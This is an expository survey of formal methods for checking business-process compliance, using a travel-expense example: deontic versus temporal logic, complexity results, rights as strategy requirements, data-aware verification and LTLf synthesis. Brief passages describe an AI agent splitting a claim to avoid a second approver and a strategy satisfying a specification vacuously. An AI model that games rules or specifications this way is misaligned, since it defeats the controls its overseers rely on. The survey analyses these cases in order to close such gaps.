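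The disputed claim also shows why the interest should depend on a breach. Governatori points out that the usual contrary-to-duty pattern, "a is obligatory, and if a does not happen then b is obligatory", depends only on whether a happens, so the company would owe interest on a disputed claim even though it had permission to wait. He therefore distinguishes compensatory obligations, which apply only after a violation. A trace that fulfils them is legal but less than ideal.

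A designer could achieve the same result without priorities by writing the exception into the rule: "if the claim is approved and not disputed, then ...". Governatori does this himself when he translates norms into temporal logic. It works for one exception, but the designer has to edit the rule again whenever the policy adds another. With priorities, the original rule stays unchanged and close to the policy sentence it represents.

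### Checking every trace against the norms

To check a process against such norms, an algorithm needs a description of what each task changes. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen annotate each task with the facts it makes true or false. A fact persists until a later task reverses it, so each execution produces a sequence of states.

An obligation in their framework has a condition that activates it, a deadline and a requirement. An achievement obligation is fulfilled if the requirement holds at least once before the deadline, as when a restaurant guest has to pay before leaving. A maintenance obligation is fulfilled only if the requirement holds the whole time, as when someone needs valid credentials for as long as they access secure data. The 30-day rule is an achievement obligation.

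Because facts persist, a careless annotation can make a process look compliant when it isn't. Suppose every submission activates an obligation to assess the documents. The handler assesses a claim and returns it, and the traveller submits new documents. The fact "assessed" is still true from the first round, so the new obligation counts as fulfilled immediately. To prevent this, the modeller has to add "not assessed" to the submission task. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* describes a similar weakness in deadline norms, where an action taken before the norm became active can satisfy it.

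A process is fully compliant if every trace fulfils all the obligations, and partially compliant if at least one trace does. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues proved that checking partial compliance is NP-complete and checking full compliance is coNP-complete. For partial compliance, this means that an algorithm can quickly confirm that a given trace is compliant, but no known algorithm can quickly find such a trace in every case. For full compliance, the same is true of a trace that breaches an obligation.

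These results hold even for processes with properly nested blocks and no loops or compensation. For example, a process might have 30 independent yes-or-no decisions, each recording one fact, and an obligation at the end that requires some complicated combination of those facts. The process is fully compliant only if the requirement holds for all 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion. Checking this amounts to testing whether a logical formula is true in every case, which is a standard coNP-complete problem. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) classifies eight variants of the compliance problem and shows that a single, permanently active obligation already makes full compliance coNP-complete if its requirement can be an arbitrary formula.

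Full compliance is much easier to verify when obligations are simple. According to *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest, 2020), it takes only polynomial time if each obligation's trigger, requirement and deadline are single facts or their negations. A single violated obligation refutes full compliance, so an algorithm can check each obligation separately. For an achievement obligation, it searches for a trace in which the trigger occurs and the deadline arrives without the requirement holding in between. The algorithm represents the process as a tree of nested blocks, evaluates the individual tasks and combines the results up the tree, without listing the traces.

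Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen cite an analysis of 604 reference models from the software company SAP, in which 406 had the required nested structure and an algorithm could convert another 78. The expense process falls outside this class because the handler can return a claim any number of times, but a designer could bring it in by limiting the returns and writing the rounds out one after another. Worst-case complexity may matter less in practice than it seems. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and colleagues acknowledge in *Efficient Full Compliance Checking of Concurrent Components for Business Process Models* that real process models are usually small enough for brute force, and they recommend faster methods mainly for settings with little computing power, such as blockchains.

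The omission of compensation matters more for the late-payment rule, because the framework would classify every late payment as non-compliant, even if the company paid interest. The temporal formula has the opposite problem, because it treats late payment with interest the same as payment on time.

### Can temporal logic represent norms?

Governatori's paper is a direct attack on the use of LTL for compliance. Its example is a fictional Privacy Act, modelled on Australian law, with three provisions:

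- Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it excuses the illegal collection.
- Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

If an organisation without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread, the destruction excuses the collection of the personal information. But the organisation never had permission to collect personal information, so it was not allowed to collect medical information either, and nothing excuses that. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

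To express this in LTL, he translates "forbidden" as "never happens" and "permitted" as "eventually happens". This looks natural because "eventually" means "not always not", just as "permitted" means "not obligatory not to". The rule "if collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information" then becomes "if the organisation never collects personal information, it never collects medical information". Because the organisation broke the first prohibition by collecting personal information, the condition is false and the second prohibition no longer applies. Its behaviour therefore counts as compliant under the formulas.

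Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that this shows only that the translation is bad. Permission to do something does not mean that anyone will eventually do it. They leave out the deontic words and describe directly which runs comply. With C for a court order, A for collecting personal information, B for destroying it and D for collecting medical information, a run contains an unexcused violation if

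> ◇(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬◇B)))

The violation formula describes runs in which, at some point, there is no court order and the organisation either collects medical information or collects personal information that it never destroys. A second formula describes runs without violations, and a third describes runs in which the organisation has made up for every violation. Every possible run satisfies exactly one of the three. The disputed case satisfies the violation formula, as the lawyers would expect.

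The same method fixes the formula for late payment. Compliant traces satisfy t, where t stands for (¬day30) U pay. Traces with a compensated breach satisfy ¬t ∧ ◇pay ∧ ◇(day30 ∧ ◇interest), and all remaining traces contain a breach that the company has not compensated. A monitor could run the corresponding automata and report late payments separately from the rest.

Governatori had anticipated part of this reply. He concedes that his paradox defeats only one formalisation, and that someone could list all the lawful paths and derive suitable formulas from them. He considers this useless because people would have to do the legal reasoning first, and because the verification would always succeed, since the specification came from the system under test. The second objection does not apply to Alechina and colleagues, who derived their formulas from the text of the Act. A company can use such formulas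 to check a process that someone else designed, and the check can fail.

The objection about legal reasoning is stronger. The formulas of Alechina and colleagues replace "permitted to collect personal information" with its only ground, the court order. If parliament later also allows collection with the person's consent, someone has to notice that this affects medical information too and revise all three formulas. In a defeasible logic, the same change requires one new rule, "consent ⇒ permission to collect personal information", and the permission to collect medical information follows by derivation.

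So LTL can separate compliant from non-compliant behaviour, at least for norms like these, despite the claim that it cannot. But LTL formulas do not represent which obligations are in force at a given moment, which norm they come from or why an exception applies, and an agent that has to justify a late payment needs this information. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) similarly criticises two LTL-based tools, MoBuCom and Compass, for mostly checking the order of tasks and missing the nuances of violation and compensation. Its criticism is not neutral, because it also presents a competing tool, Regorous, and reports successful tests of it on industry-scale problems.

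Governatori notes that his paradox also arises in standard deontic logic. If the state after a compensated breach still counts as legal, and permission means "true in some legal state", then the breach itself counts as permitted. He suspects that every logic with this definition of permission has the same problem. It may be sensible to derive the obligations with defeasible rules and then translate the result into automata for checking and monitoring.

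### Duties and rights as requirements on strategies

All these methods check traces, but some norms concern what an agent is able to do. For example, a policy may give a payment agent the right to have a person review a claim. If a trace contains no review, it doesn't show whether the agent could have obtained one.

In 2022, Zhu and De Giacomo, in *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights*, proposed a definition that captures this difference. A duty is a task that the agent must accomplish, and a right is a task that it may choose to accomplish. Both are LTLf formulas. A strategy is right-aware if it meets two conditions:

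- it fulfils the duty whatever the environment does, within the stated assumptions about the environment;
- after every step until the duty is done, the agent still has some strategy that fulfils both the duty and the right.

One example is a robot that has to clean a room off a circular hallway and has the right to recharge its battery. It can reach the room in either direction and clean it, but only the route past the charging station leaves enough battery to return to the station, so only that route preserves the right to recharge.

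Suppose the payment agent must pay within 30 days and has the right to have a person complete a review of the claim in that time, and that reviewers answer within five days of a request. An agent that always pays on day 10 is right-aware, since it could still request a review at any point until it pays. An agent that waits until day 29 to pay also fulfils its duty, but from day 26 a review might not finish in time. If reviewers could ignore requests, even the agent that pays on day 10 would not have this right, although its traces would be the same.

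A right, as Zhu and De Giacomo define it, guarantees that the agent can obtain what it has a right to, whereas a strong permission only removes a prohibition. With only a strong permission, an agent may be allowed to request a review that nobody will ever carry out. The definition can also turn a right into a duty, which a policy author might not expect. If the right is to a review before payment, paying ends the opportunity, so the only right-aware strategies are those that always obtain the review first.

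Computing a right-aware strategy is 2EXPTIME-complete, as is ordinary LTLf synthesis, so both take doubly exponential time in the worst case. Zhu and De Giacomo also consider duties that arrive later. In one example, the robot refuses to clean an additional room because it could no longer reach the charger afterwards. Zhu and De Giacomo leave the exact relationship between rights in their framework and permissions in deontic logic to future work. Other logicians start from deontic logic and use STIT ("seeing to it that") logics, which make an agent's choices part of the formula. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) is one example that also includes time.

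In an October 2025 workshop paper, Calvanese and colleagues apply the idea to business processes in general. They describe normative frames in terms of the sets of strategies from which an agent may choose, and cite Zhu and De Giacomo's work among the methods for computing them. They reason that an agent with a goal selects a way of reacting rather than a trace, and that the environment and other agents help determine which trace results. A handler who approves every claim unread can produce a flawless trace if the documents happen to be good. Judging the strategy means considering what the handler would have done with poor documents.

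Checking every trace that the handler's strategy could produce would be enough to expose this behaviour. It would not be enough to check rights, which depend on alternatives that the strategy never uses. Calvanese and colleagues don't formally define normative frames, but they suggest extending languages such as Declare with deontic notions. They also want agents to be able to guarantee compliance while justifying exceptional violations, which requires a representation that still records a justified breach as a breach.

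A norm on strategies can still be useful while the agent is running. Zhu and De Giacomo's method computes every situation from which both the duty and the right are still achievable. A monitor could use this set to report on day 26 that the payment agent can no longer count on a review, even though the payment is not yet late and no forbidden event has occurred.

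## What can be proved when rules depend on amounts, people and records?

Temporal formulas built only from event names, such as "no payment before approval", treat a 40-euro taxi ride and a 9,000-euro conference trip alike, but most company rules set limits in euros, restrict who may approve whose claims and refer to earlier records. Calvanese and colleagues say that framing has to reflect, among other things, segregation of duties, which keeps one person from controlling a whole transaction. In the Dagstuhl report by De Giacomo and colleagues, Montali lists "data-aware frames" as one extension of the finite-trace logics. Such rules are fairly easy to write, but proving that a process obeys them is much harder and sometimes impossible.

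### A rule with people and amounts in it

Suppose the travel policy contains the rule "a claim above 5,000 euros needs two different approvers, neither of them the claimant". First-order temporal logic can express it, because it adds variables and the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is") to the temporal operators. Let Claim(c, p, a) be a record that person p has claimed a euros in claim c, and let Approved(c, x) be a record that person x has approved c. The rule is then

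> □ ∀c ∀p ∀a ( pay(c) ∧ Claim(c, p, a) ∧ a > 5000 → ∃x ∃y ( Approved(c, x) ∧ Approved(c, y) ∧ x ≠ y ∧ x ≠ p ∧ y ≠ p ) )

| Symbols | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| □ | At every point in the trace, |
| ∀c ∀p ∀a | for every claim c, every person p and every amount a, |
| pay(c) | if the company is now paying c, |
| ∧ Claim(c, p, a) | and p has claimed a euros in c, |
| ∧ a > 5000 | and a is more than 5,000, |
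| → ∃x ∃y | then there are a person x and a person y such that |
| Approved(c, x) ∧ Approved(c, y) | x has approved c and y has approved c, |
| ∧ x ≠ y | and x and y are different people, |
| ∧ x ≠ p ∧ y ≠ p | and neither of them is p. |

The formula requires both approvals to exist at the moment of payment, while the English sentence leaves the timing open. The formula needs quantifiers because new claims keep arriving and nobody can list them in advance. For ten known claims and twenty known employees, a designer could write out every combination without quantifiers.

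In a real system, the condition x ≠ y compares user accounts. Two language-model agents with separate accounts therefore count as two approvers, even if both run on the same model and make the same mistake reading a receipt. A company that wants two independent judgements has to define "independent" in the rule, for example by requiring at least one human approver.

### Splitting the claim

Suppose a traveller's agent has a bill for 9,000 euros and submits it as two claims of 4,500. In each claim, a > 5000 is false, so the formula requires no second approver and the trace satisfies it. Even without instructions to cheat, an agent whose task is to get expenses reimbursed quickly may find that small claims go through faster.

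The intended rule has to refer to a running total. Let each claim also name a trip t, and let paid(p, t) be the amount that the company has already paid p for that trip. The corrected rule is

> □ ∀c ∀p ∀t ∀a ( pay(c) ∧ Claim(c, p, t, a) ∧ paid(p, t) + a > 5000 → ∃x ∃y ( Approved(c, x) ∧ Approved(c, y) ∧ x ≠ y ∧ x ≠ p ∧ y ≠ p ) )

At the first payment, the sum is 0 + 4,500 euros, so one approver is enough. At the second, it is 4,500 + 4,500 euros, so the claim needs two approvers. By then the company has paid the first 4,500 euros on a single approval. Adding up submitted claims instead of payments would reveal the split earlier, but only if the agent submits the second claim before the company pays the first.

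The formula also depends on the trip being the right unit for adding up claims. An agent could assign the two halves of an expense to different trips. A monthly total per traveller would catch that, but not two colleagues who shared a hotel room and each claimed half the bill. The company has to decide which of these counts as splitting.

### Why some processes cannot be verified

The earlier model check of the payment rule was easy because the net and the automaton could reach only eight pairs of states. Including claim numbers and amounts in the state makes the number of states infinite. Some infinite systems can still be checked, but a process that can create any number of records can simulate a counter machine.

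A counter machine is a program with two counters, each holding a whole number that is zero or more. An instruction either adds one to a counter or tests whether the counter is zero and, if it isn't, subtracts one. It also specifies which instruction runs next. If the counters have no upper limit, these machines can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it eventually stops.

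An expense process can imitate the machine as follows:

- The number of open travel claims is the first counter, and the number of open training claims is the second.
- To add one, the process opens a new claim of that kind. To subtract one, it closes a claim.
- To test for zero, it looks in the database for an open claim of that kind.
- A status field holds the current instruction.

The safety property "the status is never 'stop'" holds if and only if the machine runs forever. No algorithm can check this property for every process, because such an algorithm could also decide which counter machines stop, which is impossible.

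Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues proved the result with a Turing machine instead, storing each cell of its tape in the database (*Verification of Relational Data-Centric Dynamic Systems with External Services*, 2012). Their proof needs only a property of the form □p, where p contains no variables. Simplifying the property therefore doesn't help, because the difficulty comes from the process.

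Numbers can cause the same problem without new records, since two amounts that a process can increase, decrease and compare with zero are two counters. *A Holistic Approach for Soundness Verification of Decision-Aware Process Models (extended version)* (2018) notes that soundness is undecidable in general for Petri nets with data, particularly when arithmetic can update the data.

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives a correct answer for every process of this kind. Many individual processes can still be proved correct, and finance processes are not designed to be counter machines. But any tool that accepts all such processes and never gives a wrong answer will sometimes run forever or stop without an answer, and there is no general way to tell in advance when.

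### Limiting what is present at once

Bagheri Hariri and colleagues look for restrictions under which an algorithm always finishes. In their model, a process consists of a relational database and a set of actions that change it. New values come from external services, which can be web services or people filling in forms. The most useful restriction is state-boundedness, which requires the number of distinct values in the database to always stay below a fixed limit. Any number of values may still pass through the database over time.

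The restriction works because the rules in this model can only test whether two values are equal, so claim 1041 and claim 7730 are interchangeable if they relate to the rest of the database in the same way. When the process needs a new claim number, the algorithm can therefore reuse the number of a claim that has left the database. Once the algorithm has collected 3b different values, at least b of them are in neither the initial database nor the current one, which is enough for any next step. It then needs no more new values, so the number of states is finite and ordinary model checking applies.

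This reuse limits what a property may refer to. A formula can track a claim from one state to the next only while the claim stays in the database. "No receipt is reimbursed twice" breaks this condition if the receipt leaves the database between the two payments, because its number may then refer to another receipt. Bagheri Hariri and colleagues prove that verification becomes undecidable again if formulas may refer to values that have disappeared, even in a state-bounded process. If the company instead keeps every receipt, the database grows without limit and the process is no longer state-bounded. This common accounting rule therefore fits within these limits only if receipts expire.

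Another limitation is that equality tests alone can't determine whether an amount is above 5,000 euros. An external service has to supply that answer, and the proof has to cover every answer the service might give.

An appendix to the same paper models travel reimbursement at a university. An employee enters a name, a hotel and a flight. An accountant confirms the request or returns it for changes, as often as necessary. Once the request is confirmed, the system accepts the next one. The database holds only one request at a time, so the process is state-bounded however many requests pass through it.

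One property in the appendix is that the accountant eventually decides every request. Returning a request counts as a decision, so the accountant could return a request endlessly without violating this property. Another is that the accountant never confirms a request without a flight cost. The published rules do not seem to guarantee this, because the model allows the accountant to give either answer whatever the flight record contains. A model checker should therefore find a counterexample, and the designer would have to add a flight-cost check to the process. The same would apply if a language-model agent replaced the accountant.

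### Do real processes meet the condition?

Checking whether a process is state-bounded is itself undecidable. Bagheri Hariri and colleagues therefore provide a test that takes polynomial time and never wrongly accepts a process, but may reject one that is bounded. The test builds a graph of how actions copy values between tables and where new values enter. It looks for a loop that keeps producing new values and feeds them into another loop that keeps copying them, such as a form that people fill in repeatedly, feeding an archive that nobody clears. The basic test rejects the university process, but a refined version accepts it because starting a new request clears the old one.

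*Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2015) applies the same condition, boundedness, to the situation calculus, the logic of actions behind ConGolog, and gives sufficient conditions for it that are meant to be easy to use in practice. *Verification of Data-aware Business Processes in the Presence of Ontologies* (2016) lists several more decidability results that assume boundedness, including results for systems in which many agents work on shared data.

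A single expense claim meets the condition because a form has a fixed number of fields and a company can limit the number of receipts. A whole department meets it if there is a limit on open claims. If 2,000 employees may each have five open claims, the bound is 10,000. This satisfies the theorem but is unworkable in practice, because the finite model can grow exponentially with the description of the process. Archives do not meet the condition, and companies usually have to keep accounting records for years.

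The university example avoids modelling the archive by dividing the system in two. The request system holds one request, and an audit system checks the accepted requests against exchange rates. A log between them collects every accepted request. Bagheri Hariri and colleagues don't specify this log, and their audit model starts from a fixed copy of it, so neither model includes the log's growth. This is a reasonable way to prove properties of each half, but proving a rule about the full history of requests would require modelling the log.

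State-boundedness is thus realistic for individual cases and for rules about work in progress. For rules about the past, a designer should replace the archive with the few facts that the rules use. For example, the splitting rule needs one total per traveller and trip, not every old claim. These totals still accumulate unless the company deletes them when it closes a trip.

### Petri nets with data

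A data Petri net adds variables to a workflow net. Each transition can have a condition on the variables and can change their values. Suppose the expense net gets a variable a for the amount and two transitions after submission:

> one approver, if a < 5000
> two approvers, if a > 5000

Without the conditions, the net is sound. With them, a claim for exactly 5,000 euros is stuck. An SMT solver finds such errors automatically. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, and an SMT solver is a program that decides whether some values satisfy a formula over numbers, strings and other data types. Here the formula describes an amount for which neither transition can fire:

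> a ≥ 0 ∧ ¬(a < 5000) ∧ ¬(a > 5000)

The solver returns a = 5000, and the designer changes the first condition to a ≤ 5000.

Other errors depend on conditions that are far apart in the process. Suppose the branch for large claims (a > 5000) contains an express payment with the condition a ≤ 3000. No amount satisfies both conditions, so the payment step is dead. If the approvers can reduce the amount before that step, the solver needs a second variable, a′, for the new value. The formula a > 5000 ∧ a′ ≤ a ∧ a′ ≤ 3000 has a solution, for example a = 6000 and a′ = 2000, so the step can fire.

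Loops make this harder, because every round adds more variables. An algorithm can summarise the past in a formula about the current values, such as "with the handler, and a is at most 5,000", instead of listing all the rounds. The algorithm finishes if only finitely many summaries can arise. This is certain if the conditions only compare a fixed set of variables and constants with each other, since these have finitely many possible orderings. With addition, the algorithm may never finish, because each round can produce a new sum.

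Felli, Montali and Winkler (2022), in *Soundness of Data-Aware Processes with Arithmetic Conditions*, extended the soundness check to conditions with arithmetic, which earlier methods had excluded. They validated their prototype, which uses existing SMT solvers, on examples from the literature and synthetic variants of these, so the results are limited evidence of how it would handle a large company's models. *Linear-Time Verification of Data-Aware Processes Modulo Theories via Covers and Automata* (2023) goes beyond soundness to temporal rules on finite traces, such as the rule that a shop gives discounts only to eligible customers. The paper also identifies a condition called finite data history that strictly generalises several earlier decidability results.

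### Rules over data for an agent nobody can inspect

These methods need a model of the process. In *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)*, Gianola, Montali and Winkler (2026) study the case where only the trace is available. In their example, an agent receives offers for concert tickets and must keep the cheapest one bookmarked. Its owner cannot inspect the agent, but can write the expected behaviour as a formula that compares each new price with the previously bookmarked price.

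Like the combined automaton that exposed the conflict between the payment and audit rules, their monitor checks how the trace could continue. For example, if the formula also requires the agent to end up with a particular 100-euro ticket, the monitor reports a permanent violation as soon as the agent bookmarks a cheaper ticket for the same concert, because an agent that follows the rule will never go back to the more expensive one.

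No procedure can do this for every formula with linear arithmetic. Gianola and colleagues prove that it is possible for several restricted classes. In one class, formulas can look up facts in a database that doesn't change, but can only compare numbers, not add them. The links between tables must not form a cycle. Links from claims to trips and from trips to travellers are acceptable, but a link from an employee to a manager is not, because managers are also employees and the link leads back to the same table. A rule that nobody in the claimant's chain of command may approve the claim can therefore fall outside this class. Another of their results suggests that assuming a maximum number of levels in the hierarchy might help, because repeated lookups could then produce only finitely many people.

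The two-approver rule for a single claim fits this class because it only compares the amount with 5,000 and three names with one another. The Dagstuhl group's rule against raising an item's price from one proposal to the next seems to fit too, at least for a fixed list of items. The splitting rule does not fit, because it adds amounts. It also falls outside bounded lookback, a class in which a formula may depend only on a limited chain of earlier values. A running total depends on every earlier payment.

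A programmer can still monitor the splitting rule by keeping the total in a variable and comparing it with 5,000 euros, but the general method isn't guaranteed to finish. If all amounts are in whole cents and none is negative, it is also easy to limit the total to a finite number of values. Once it exceeds 5,000 euros, its exact value no longer matters, so 500,001 values from 0 to 5,000.00 and one more for "above 5,000" are enough for each traveller and trip. Refunds would invalidate this shortcut, because they could bring the total back below the limit.

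Gianola and colleagues implemented their method in a tool called MONTHE, which uses the SMT solver cvc5, and tested it on 21 properties with five traces each. The published table omits the unit of time, which is presumably seconds. For 19 of the properties, the total for all five traces was below 7. The other two, which describe the complete dynamics of a system, took 158 and 121. Most of that time went into building the automaton, which the tool can reuse, and the monitoring itself took less than 2 for each property. This is fast enough for expense claims. However, the experiments are preliminary, and the method assumes that facts about known items never change. Gianola and colleagues leave updates, such as a new price for an old ticket, to future work.

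### What a single request can show

Many companies control software with a per-request authorisation policy. Its input is a single request (who wants to do what to which record) and some context, such as the time, and its output is "permit" or "deny". Such a policy can limit each payment to 5,000 euros, prevent people from approving their own claims and reserve certain actions for managers. Checks on the arguments of an agent's tool calls often work the same way.

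Policies that decide each request without using earlier ones are comparatively easy to verify. To prove that nobody can approve their own claim, one can use an SMT solver to search for a request in which the approver is the claimant and the policy permits the approval. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the result covers every possible request, with no limit on the number of claims.

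For the same reason, the policy cannot enforce the splitting rule by itself. Suppose the agent requests payment of a claim for 4,500 euros with one approval. The rule permits the payment if the company has paid nothing for the trip, but forbids it if the company has already paid 4,500 euros. The request is identical in both cases, so the policy must return the same decision. Any policy of this kind therefore either blocks a legitimate payment or allows a split claim.

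The usual solution is to put the history into the request. If the payment system adds the current total to the context, the policy only has to compare two numbers. But the guarantee then depends on the total being correct. The system has to update the total together with each payment, because otherwise two simultaneous requests could both be checked against a total of zero. It also has to count payments made through other channels, and the agent must not be able to change the total. These are properties of the process, and checking the policy does not prove them. A policy also cannot enforce the duty to pay within 30 days, because it is evaluated only when the agent makes a request, and the agent may never request the payment.

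## Can an agent's decisions be computed so that it reaches its goal within the rules?

To guarantee that an agent gets something done, such as paying a claim that is due, we have to know what it should do in every situation it may meet. Synthesis computes this from a formula that states the rules and the goal. The algorithm tries to construct a winning strategy, which satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. A formula is called realisable if it has a winning strategy.

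The simplest setting has a single agent, and everybody else in the process belongs to the environment.

### A game between handler and traveller

In a small version of the expense process, the handler is the agent. In each round, the handler asks for documents, approves the claim or denies it. After a request, the traveller either sends the documents or does not. An approval or a denial ends the case. The handler must not approve the claim before the traveller sends the documents, which is the precedence constraint (¬approve) W send.

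Can the handler guarantee "eventually decide", ◇(approve ∨ deny), without breaking this rule? And can it guarantee "eventually approve", ◇approve? Synthesis answers both questions in five steps:

1. The designer states who controls what. The handler controls "ask", "approve" and "deny", and the traveller controls "send".
2. An algorithm translates the rule and the goal into a deterministic finite automaton. A nondeterministic one would not do, because it may guess how the trace will continue, whereas the handler has to act before it knows.
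3. The automaton becomes the board of a game. Its states are the positions, and the handler's action and the traveller's response together determine the next position.
4. The algorithm starts from the positions where the handler has reached the goal and works backwards, collecting every position from which the handler can force a win.
5. If the starting position is in the collection, the algorithm reads off a strategy. In each winning position, the handler takes the action that brought this position into the collection.

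The same small board serves for both goals:

| Position | ask, documents arrive | ask, nothing arrives | approve | deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no documents (start) | documents | no documents | breach | denied |
| documents | documents | documents | approved | denied |

Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, write the backward computation as follows, where F is the set of target positions:

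> Win₀ = F
> Winᵢ₊₁ = Winᵢ ∪ PreC(Winᵢ)

PreC(S), the controllable preimage of S, contains every position in which the agent has an action that leads into S however the environment responds. The computation stops when a round adds no new positions.

For "eventually decide", F consists of "approved" and "denied". The handler can approve from "documents" and deny from "no documents", so both positions join the set in the first round. The handler starts at "no documents", so it can guarantee a decision. The resulting strategy satisfies the specification, but no company would want it, because it denies every claim immediately without asking for anything.

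For "eventually approve", F contains only "approved". The first round adds the position "documents", but no round adds "no documents". Approving from "no documents" breaks the rule, denying ends the case without approval, and asking may leave the handler in the same position. The goal is therefore unrealisable, because no strategy can reach it within the rule if the traveller never sends anything.

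The order of moves also matters, and in this game the handler acts before the traveller responds. Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool*, define both orders and give a formula that an agent can satisfy only if it sees the environment's current input before acting. For expenses, a similar rule would be "approve in exactly those rounds in which documents arrive". A modeller who chooses the wrong order may get a strategy that depends on information the agent does not have yet.

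### What synthesis costs

Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner introduced the synthesis problem for LTL in 1989, and De Giacomo and Vardi solved the version for LTLf in 2015. Both problems are 2EXPTIME-complete.

For LTLf, the doubly exponential growth comes from translating the formula into an automaton. Once the board exists, an algorithm can solve the game in time proportional to the board's size. Duret-Lutz and colleagues show that a formula with n subformulas needs at most 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, which is more than four billion for n = 5. The handler's board has five positions, so the bound is a poor estimate for short rules. Even simple formulas can require many transitions, because each state needs a next state for every combination of the variables' values. Tools store these transitions compactly in decision diagrams, which are graphs where combinations with the same outcome share nodes.

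De Giacomo and colleagues write that LTLf synthesis is widely regarded as a success story because its tools scale well in practice. Published measurements support this, although De Giacomo also co-wrote the paper that reports them. In that paper, Duret-Lutz and colleagues compared their tool, ltlfsynt, with seven others on 1,397 specifications from the annual synthesis competition, allowing 15 minutes and 4 GB of memory for each. In its best configuration, ltlfsynt determined whether the formula was realisable in 1,374 cases, compared with 1,236 for Nike, the best of the other tools. Part of this lead comes from simplifying the specifications beforehand, since ltlfsynt solved only 1,287 without this step.

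The problem is harder than these totals suggest, because 1,237 of the specifications are random conjunctions, which often split into independent parts. The 120 specifications that describe two-player games are harder. Of these, ltlfsynt solved 99 and the next best tool solved 40. On one version of Nim, in which players take objects from heaps, ltlfsynt took less than a tenth of a second. Two of the other tools took 153 and 455 seconds, and the remaining five ran out of time or memory. However, ltlfsynt's running time can still grow exponentially. For four successive sizes of a counter game, one configuration of ltlfsynt took 17, 43, 121 and 381 seconds.

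None of these specifications comes from a business process, and Duret-Lutz and colleagues left out some that were too large for any tool. They also measured only how fast the tools decide realisability. Their tool can output the strategy itself, but they describe that part as preliminary and leave ensuring its correctness to future work. Since a company would run the strategy, it should check it separately with a model checker. It seems safe to conclude that current tools can handle decisions of the handler's size, and probably considerably larger ones. The experiments give little indication of whether the tools could handle a complete purchasing process with hundreds of variables.

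All this assumes the agent sees everything relevant. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) extends ltlfsynt to agents that cannot see some of the inputs. The algorithm works with belief states, each of which groups the possibilities the agent cannot tell apart. Suppose the handler cannot see whether a receipt is genuine, and a rule forbids approving forged ones. The handler then cannot guarantee approval, even if the traveller always sends something, because any approval might break the rule.

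### Assuming that the documents will come

Suppose the company assumes that the traveller sends the documents whenever the handler asks. This removes the outcome "ask, nothing arrives" from the board. Asking now always leads to "documents", so the second round of the backward computation adds "no documents" to the winning positions. The handler can guarantee approval by asking and then approving. A weaker assumption, that the traveller ignores at most two requests, is also enough if the positions record how many requests the traveller has ignored.

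It is tempting to express an assumption A by synthesising a strategy for A → G instead of the goal G. Let A be "the documents eventually arrive", ◇send, and let G be "eventually approve". The formula is then

> ◇send → ◇approve

The handler can satisfy the specification by denying the claim at once. This ends the case, so the documents never arrive. The assumption on the left side of the implication is then false, which makes the implication true.

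This would be harder to notice in a larger process. For example, a purchasing agent might be required to deliver goods on time if its supplier ships on time. It could satisfy the implication by choosing a supplier that is always late.

An assumption should therefore restrict what the environment may do, independently of the agent's choices. De Giacomo and colleagues apply this to the process specification by allowing the environment only strategies that comply with it whatever the agents do, and by requiring that at least one such strategy exist. The assumption ◇send fails this test because the traveller cannot make sure that documents arrive if the handler denies the claim before asking for them. "Whenever the handler asks, the traveller sends the documents" passes because the traveller can keep to it however the handler behaves.

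A winning strategy must then reach the goal against every traveller strategy that the assumption allows. Denying at once no longer wins, because the allowed travellers would have sent the documents and the handler would not have approved.

To compute a strategy, De Giacomo and colleagues turn assumptions about other agents back into an implication, but with a different left side. The left side is now true when the others could have produced the trace while following their allowed strategies. A trace that consists of a single denial meets this condition, because nobody asked the traveller for documents and so the traveller did nothing wrong. Since the handler did not approve, the implication is false and the handler fails. With this change, standard synthesis algorithms apply, and the problem remains 2EXPTIME-complete.

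An agent can still undermine an assumption in ways the model does not capture. If the system records "ask" whenever the handler sends an email, an email to an old address counts as asking. The traveller then appears to have broken the assumption, even though they never saw the request. The company should record "ask" only when the request has reached the traveller.

### When no strategy is certain to succeed

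If the company does not want to rely on the traveller, "eventually approve" remains unrealisable, but asking for the documents is still clearly better than denying at once. Benjamin Aminof, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Sasha Rubin formalised this idea in 2021 in *Best-effort synthesis: Doing your best is not harder than giving up*.

One strategy dominates another if it reaches the goal against every environment strategy that the other succeeds against. It strictly dominates the other if it also succeeds against at least one environment strategy that the other fails against. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy strictly dominates it.

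With approval as the goal, three strategies for the handler compare as follows:

| Traveller | Deny at once | Ask once, deny if nothing arrives | Keep asking until documents arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| sends at the first request | not approved | approved | approved |
| sends at the second request | not approved | not approved | approved |
| never sends | not approved | not approved | not approved |

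Asking once strictly dominates denying at once, because it leads to approval when the traveller answers the first request and does no worse otherwise. Asking repeatedly strictly dominates asking once. Of the three strategies, only asking repeatedly is best-effort.

Equivalently, whatever has happened so far, a best-effort strategy must guarantee the goal if that is now possible, and otherwise keep it achievable with the environment's help. For instance, once the documents are there, the handler can guarantee approval, so it must do so. According to *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025), if a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones.

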